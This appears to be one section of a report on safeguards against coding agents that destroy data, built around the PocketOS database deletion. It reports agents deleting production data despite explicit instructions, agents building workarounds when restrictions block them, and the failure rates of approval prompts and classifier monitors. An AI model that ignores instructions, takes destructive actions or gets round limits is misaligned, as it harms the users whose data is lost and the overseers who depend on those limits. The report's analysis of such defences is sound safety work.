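The safeguards most likely to prevent another incident like PocketOS are limits that don't depend on the agent's judgment, such as a token that can't delete databases or a backup the agent can't reach. Asking people to approve an agent's actions catches fewer mistakes than it seems to. The case for hard limits is still based mostly on how they work, because hardly anyone has measured how much damage they prevent.

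| What the safeguard relies on | Examples | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent behaving well | Instructions, prompts, training | A mistaken belief about what an action will do |
| A person noticing | Approval requests, code review | Habit, haste, commands that are hard to read |
| The system enforcing a limit | Narrow permissions, short-lived tokens, separate production accounts, soft delete, backups out of reach, automatic rollback | Bad configuration, or a kind of damage the limit doesn't cover |

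### Why instructions aren't enough

Jason Lemkin told Replit's agent in capital letters to change nothing, and PocketOS's agent worked under a rule against destructive commands. Both agents deleted data anyway. Crane concludes that such rules are only advice to the model, and that the hosting company's systems have to enforce them. He wants deletions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner.

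Instructions help with writing code, according to the 200-app audit and most of the ETH Zurich experiments. A team can test code before it goes live, so an instruction that usually works is worth having. Such an instruction is poor protection for a database that an agent can delete in one step.

Sometimes the only safeguard available is an instruction to the agent. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, dimau asked Railway's user forum for a read-only token so that an agent couldn't delete production data. The accepted reply said that Railway had none and recommended telling the agent to ask before doing anything destructive.

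### How closely people check what they approve

A popular safeguard is to have the agent ask a person before it acts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions. Yet 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. This was almost as common among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code (61%) as among the others (67%).

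Knowing the risks didn't help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after adjusting for how much each person used agents. The figures are self-reported, and a quick approval is reasonable when the action is harmless.

Usage data suggest the same habit. The 93% approval rate mentioned earlier comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%. Most of those requests were probably safe, so Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with an agent and were asked to approve one clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in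 a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers had no data of their own at stake, so an engineer guarding a real database might do better. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it was promoting auto mode, an alternative in which a separate model checks each action. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it had missed, so using both checks would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

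Auto mode does less well on real mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from employees' sessions. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user, for example by treating a request to clean up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves. That advice makes sense only if such reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

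People without a software background can do better than 13.6% when the requests are few and clear. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 such people supervise a simulated agent that handled everyday tasks such as email and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of those seven (calculated from Yan's totals). One likely reason is that more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones.

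Yan also tested whether people did better if they wrote rules in advance, such as "never" for deletions. They did worse, blocking only about 40%. For 114 of the 140 rules, they chose "ask", which sent the decision back to them later, and they approved most of the agent's requests. The clinic's manager would probably choose "ask" too, because she can't foresee every case.

The wording of an approval request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the request didn't tell the user enough. For example, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` approves everything in that script, but the request doesn't show the script's contents.

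People may consider an agent's requests more carefully if they are asked to make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, but only 3% of its requests for single actions. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking a design. Still, the clinic's manager can see from a plan that the agent intends to delete something, which might not be clear from a command.

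### What Railway offered and what it changed

Railway's response to the PocketOS deletion shows how hard limits work. A program that sends requests to Railway needs a token, and Railway's *Public API* describes four ways to get one:

- An account token reaches everything the user can reach, in every workspace. PocketOS's agent found one of these.
- A workspace token reaches one workspace, such as a team's shared projects.
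- A project token reaches a single environment in one project, such as staging.
- With OAuth, the user signs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces or projects a program may use.

The first three safeguards limit where a program can act but not what it can do there, so a narrower token might not have saved PocketOS's database. Abdelwahab says the company will review how it presents the choice, to make it obvious what each token can access.

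Short-lived tokens limit when a program can act. Railway runs a connection for AI agents that uses OAuth, so no token is stored in a file where another agent could find it, and each token soon expires. Abdelwahab adds that an agent can't "go rogue" because the connection offers only a fixed set of tools, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target. Expiry also does little to restrain a program that can renew its access. According to Railway's *Scopes and User Consent*, users can let a program obtain new tokens without signing in again.

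A separate production account is a stricter version of the same idea. The team keeps staging and production under different logins, so a token from one doesn't work in the other. This fails if someone leaves a production token on the computer where the agent works.

Soft delete lets users undo a mistaken deletion that other safeguards failed to prevent. Until the PocketOS incident, Railway's 48-hour undo period covered only deletions made in its dashboard. Another customer had run into that gap around 13 April 2026, eleven days before PocketOS. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee confirms that deletions sent by a program were immediate and permanent. Railway has since extended the undo period to these deletions (*Changelog #0288*), and it now also delays deleting the volume's backups.

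This table shows where each safeguard would have interrupted the events at PocketOS.

| Safeguard | What it would have stopped | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can read only the files its task needs | Finding the token | The task itself may need a powerful token |
| Tokens that expire within hours | Using the token, which would probably have expired | Damage done before it expires |
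| A separate production account, or a token limited to staging | The deletion request | Someone stores a production token nearby |
| A token that can change only web domains, which Railway's tokens don't allow | The deletion request | The agent takes a website offline |
| Soft delete for every request | The immediate loss of the volume and its backups | Nobody notices within 48 hours |
| A daily copy held by another company | The apparent loss of three months of bookings | Losing up to a day of bookings |

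Of these safeguards, only soft delete required no action from PocketOS. Crane would have had to set up the others, and he didn't know that his token could delete anything. A safe default from the host protects customers like the clinic, who wouldn't know to ask for it.

### Damage that soft delete and backups miss

Soft delete covers deleted volumes, but not data deleted from a database on an intact volume. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer called docrocket-mad lost a business's bookings and financial records to a single database command. The customer had read about PocketOS's recovery and asked for the same help, but was told that Railway's safeguards cover only deleted volumes and that, because the volume was intact, only backups the customer had switched on could have helped.

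Two other users lost data through similar gaps. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) describes replacing a volume and then learning that the 48 hours apply to a deleted volume but not to a wiped one. In *data loss on production Postgres, need PITR / volume snapshot restore*, jguilhermesl (2026) describes emptying a live database by giving its address to Prisma's comparison tool, the same mistake Claude Opus 5 made in July. jguilhermesl doesn't say whether an agent ran the command. A database login without permission to drop tables would probably have prevented this loss.

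Backups can restore data that an agent deletes if the agent can't delete the backups too. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its ordinary backups. It also recommends exporting the data every night to a separate storage area. But the guide's example creates that storage in the same project as the database, so an agent with an account token could probably delete both. A copy stored with another company, under a login the agent doesn't have, would be safer.

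Slow corruption is harder to recover from, because each new backup copies the damage. Suppose an agent's change to the clinic's app on 1 March starts saving some appointments under the wrong patient, and nobody notices until 5 April. Railway can keep a continuous record of changes and use it to restore a database to any chosen moment. According to Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery*, this record goes back roughly four weeks for Postgres databases and seven days for MySQL, so by 5 April it no longer covers the time before the fault. Railway keeps daily backups for six days. Only a monthly backup, which it keeps for three months, would predate the fault.

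Going back to that copy would also erase more than a month of correct bookings, so the clinic would have to restore it beside the live database and work out which rows to repair. A daily check, such as comparing yesterday's bookings with the confirmation emails, would limit the damage better than keeping backups for longer.

Restoring a backup can destroy data. When a Railway customer restores an ordinary backup, Railway removes all the newer ones. An agent rushing to fix an outage could therefore restore too old a backup and delete the one it needed, unless someone reviews the change before it takes effect.

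### Checks before and after a change goes live

Scanning code and having a model repair it removes many warnings. In Surikov's tests, the average number of warnings per program fell by 42% when the repairing model received another model's review, and by 57% when it also received the scanners' findings. The second figure probably overstates the benefit, because the same scanners then measured the result. Some repairs also introduced new problems, as described earlier.

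A team can apply similar checks to infrastructure files. A policy check can reject a Terraform plan, which is a preview of the changes, if it breaks a rule such as "never delete a database". Terraform can also reject any plan that would destroy a resource marked as protected, which could have stopped the deletion at DataTalks.Club. That protection wouldn't have helped PocketOS, where the agent sent its request directly to the host without a Terraform plan.

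Researchers have counted how many scanner warnings models can clear, but no published study seems to measure whether teams that enforce policy checks have fewer leaks or outages. For now, these checks are a sensible but unproven recommendation.

The same is true of staged release with automatic rollback. The team gives the new version to a small share of users, compares their error rate with everyone else's, and has a program restore the old version if the new one does worse. If a change breaks bookings completely but reaches only 5% of users, the other 95% can still book. But the clinic takes about 50 bookings a day, so 5% is two or three people a day, too few to reveal anything except a total failure.

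Rollback restores code but not data, so it can't bring back rows that the new version deleted. It also misses faults that cause no errors, such as a page that shows customers each other's invoices.

### What the limits cost

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of the downside of restricting agents. They gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks, first without restrictions and then under a strict policy like those at large companies. The policy let agents reach only an approved list of websites, made most folders read-only and removed administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about the policy, so they discovered each limit when an action failed.

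Every agent's task completion rate fell, by 7 to 18 percentage points, and its cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5's completion rate fell the least, but its cost rose by far the most, because agents that meet a barrier tend to build a way around it instead of stopping. For example, an agent that can't download a tool might compile it from source code.

The averages overstate how much the policy hurts ordinary work. Seven of the tasks were impossible under the policy. For another 32, the benchmark's standard solution no longer worked but a different one did, and the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the remaining 50, it barely changed (73.8% to 71.8%). A team could test its usual jobs under a planned restriction to find out in advance which ones would suffer. Telling the agents what the policy forbids might also reduce wasted effort, though the experiment didn't test this.

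Davidovich and colleagues didn't measure how much the restrictions improved safety. Their policy also left all files readable, so an agent could still have found a token like the one at PocketOS. The list of approved websites might have kept the agent from using it, though.

Some limits on agents save time. A sandbox is a closed-off space where an agent can act freely but can't reach anything outside. Mistakes inside it matter less, so the agent doesn't need to ask for approval as often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's approval requests by 84%. The drawback is that someone has to adjust the sandbox whenever the agent needs something new.

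Backups are cheap by comparison. Railway charges $0.015 per gigabyte a month, so storing 20 gigabytes of exported data costs 30 cents a month. The 48-hour delay costs customers almost nothing.

### When an agent also writes the safeguards

The clinic's manager can't write a permission policy or a backup script, so she would ask an agent to write them. If the agent misunderstands the system, the safeguards it writes may contain the same mistake. For example, an agent that wrongly assumes one database holds all the appointments will back up only that one.

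One proposal is to work out an agent's permissions afresh for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that this is feasible because the task arrives as text that software can read. It also points out that an agent can't misuse a token it never receives, however capable it is. But something still has to decide which permissions a task needs. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites research in which leading models withheld access that tasks needed and also granted access that they didn't need.

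People don't reliably write safe permission rules either. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users in June 2026 had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of those rules allowed practically anything. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules. By default, it also blocks an agent from changing its own permission settings, which matters more here because a limit that the agent can remove works only if the agent complies with it.

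Testing a safeguard is easier than understanding its configuration. Before each run, Davidovich and colleagues' software tried to do what the policy was supposed to forbid, and discarded the run if any attempt succeeded. A team can run a similar test by using the agent's token to try to delete a disposable test database. If the deletion works, the permission is too broad, no matter who wrote it. The clinic's manager could ask a freelancer to run this test once and repeat it after any change to the permissions.

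### Keeping people able to step in

Recording why a team made its decisions, running practice incidents and limiting unread changes could all slow the loss of understanding, but there is little evidence for them. Storey recommends keeping such records, though nobody seems to have tested how much they help when an AI-built system fails.

Industries where failures are rare have long practiced for them, and Bainbridge argued that operators of automated plants need more practice. The simplest drill for a software team is restoring a backup. Railway's guide suggests restoring into a spare database, comparing it with the live one, and recording how long this took and how old the backup was. If PocketOS had done this in April, Crane would have learned that his newest independent copy was three months old. The guide puts the spare database on the production server and deletes it at the end, so a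 separate server would be safer, especially if an agent runs the drill.

A drill shows whether the backup works. It may also keep engineers good at diagnosis, but that is less certain because no study has followed teams with and without drills while agents run their systems.

Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% agreed that reading line by line couldn't keep up with what agents produce. A rule that someone must read everything would therefore probably fail. A narrower rule might work, under which nobody merges a change to permissions, deletions or the layout of the data until a person can explain what it does. Wu and colleagues advise teams to agree on such rules because developers differ widely in how much freedom they give agents.

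In the survey, developers who looked at a line-by-line comparison of old and new code were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without careful review. This is some evidence that reading the comparison makes people more careful, but not proof, because people who are already careful may be more likely to read it.

A log of agents' actions would help after an incident, but only 20% of the developers kept one. Without a log, the engineer who takes over from a failing agent has to ask the agent what it changed.

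### Who pays for the damage

Software contracts commonly cap a supplier's liability at a modest sum, such as the fees the customer has paid, and exclude lost profits. Lovable likewise holds customers responsible for protecting the data in their apps. A small company that loses its database may therefore receive far less in compensation than the loss cost it. Before Railway recovered the data, Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers.

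The European Union is about to change this for individuals. Its new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. An injured person must show a defect, damage and a link between them, but doesn't have to show that the company was careless. A court can presume the defect if the company withholds relevant evidence. Contracts can't exclude this liability.

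The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. Neither PocketOS nor the car rental companies could have claimed under it, and the clinic couldn't claim for its lost appointments. A patient whose injury got worse because the app had lost a treatment note might be able to claim.

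That patient could have a claim against the clinic itself. The directive treats a business that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, so a clinic whose agent wrote the app might be liable for its defects. The agent's maker could also be liable if the agent was defective, but it is unclear when an agent's wrong decision counts as a defect, and courts have yet to rule on this.

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security duties for companies that sell software and connected devices in the EU. Under the text adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents affecting product security since 11 September 2026. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem. From 11 December 2027, when the main duties start, products must come without known exploitable vulnerabilities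 and with secure default settings, and manufacturers must normally fix vulnerabilities for at least five years.

A coding tool that developers install on their computers would generally fall under the act. Many online services don't unless they are part of a product, so a clinic's own booking site is probably outside it. Regulators can fine manufacturers up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the fines don't compensate customers. The duty to report exploited vulnerabilities wouldn't apply when an agent uses a valid token to delete a database, because no attacker has exploited a vulnerability.
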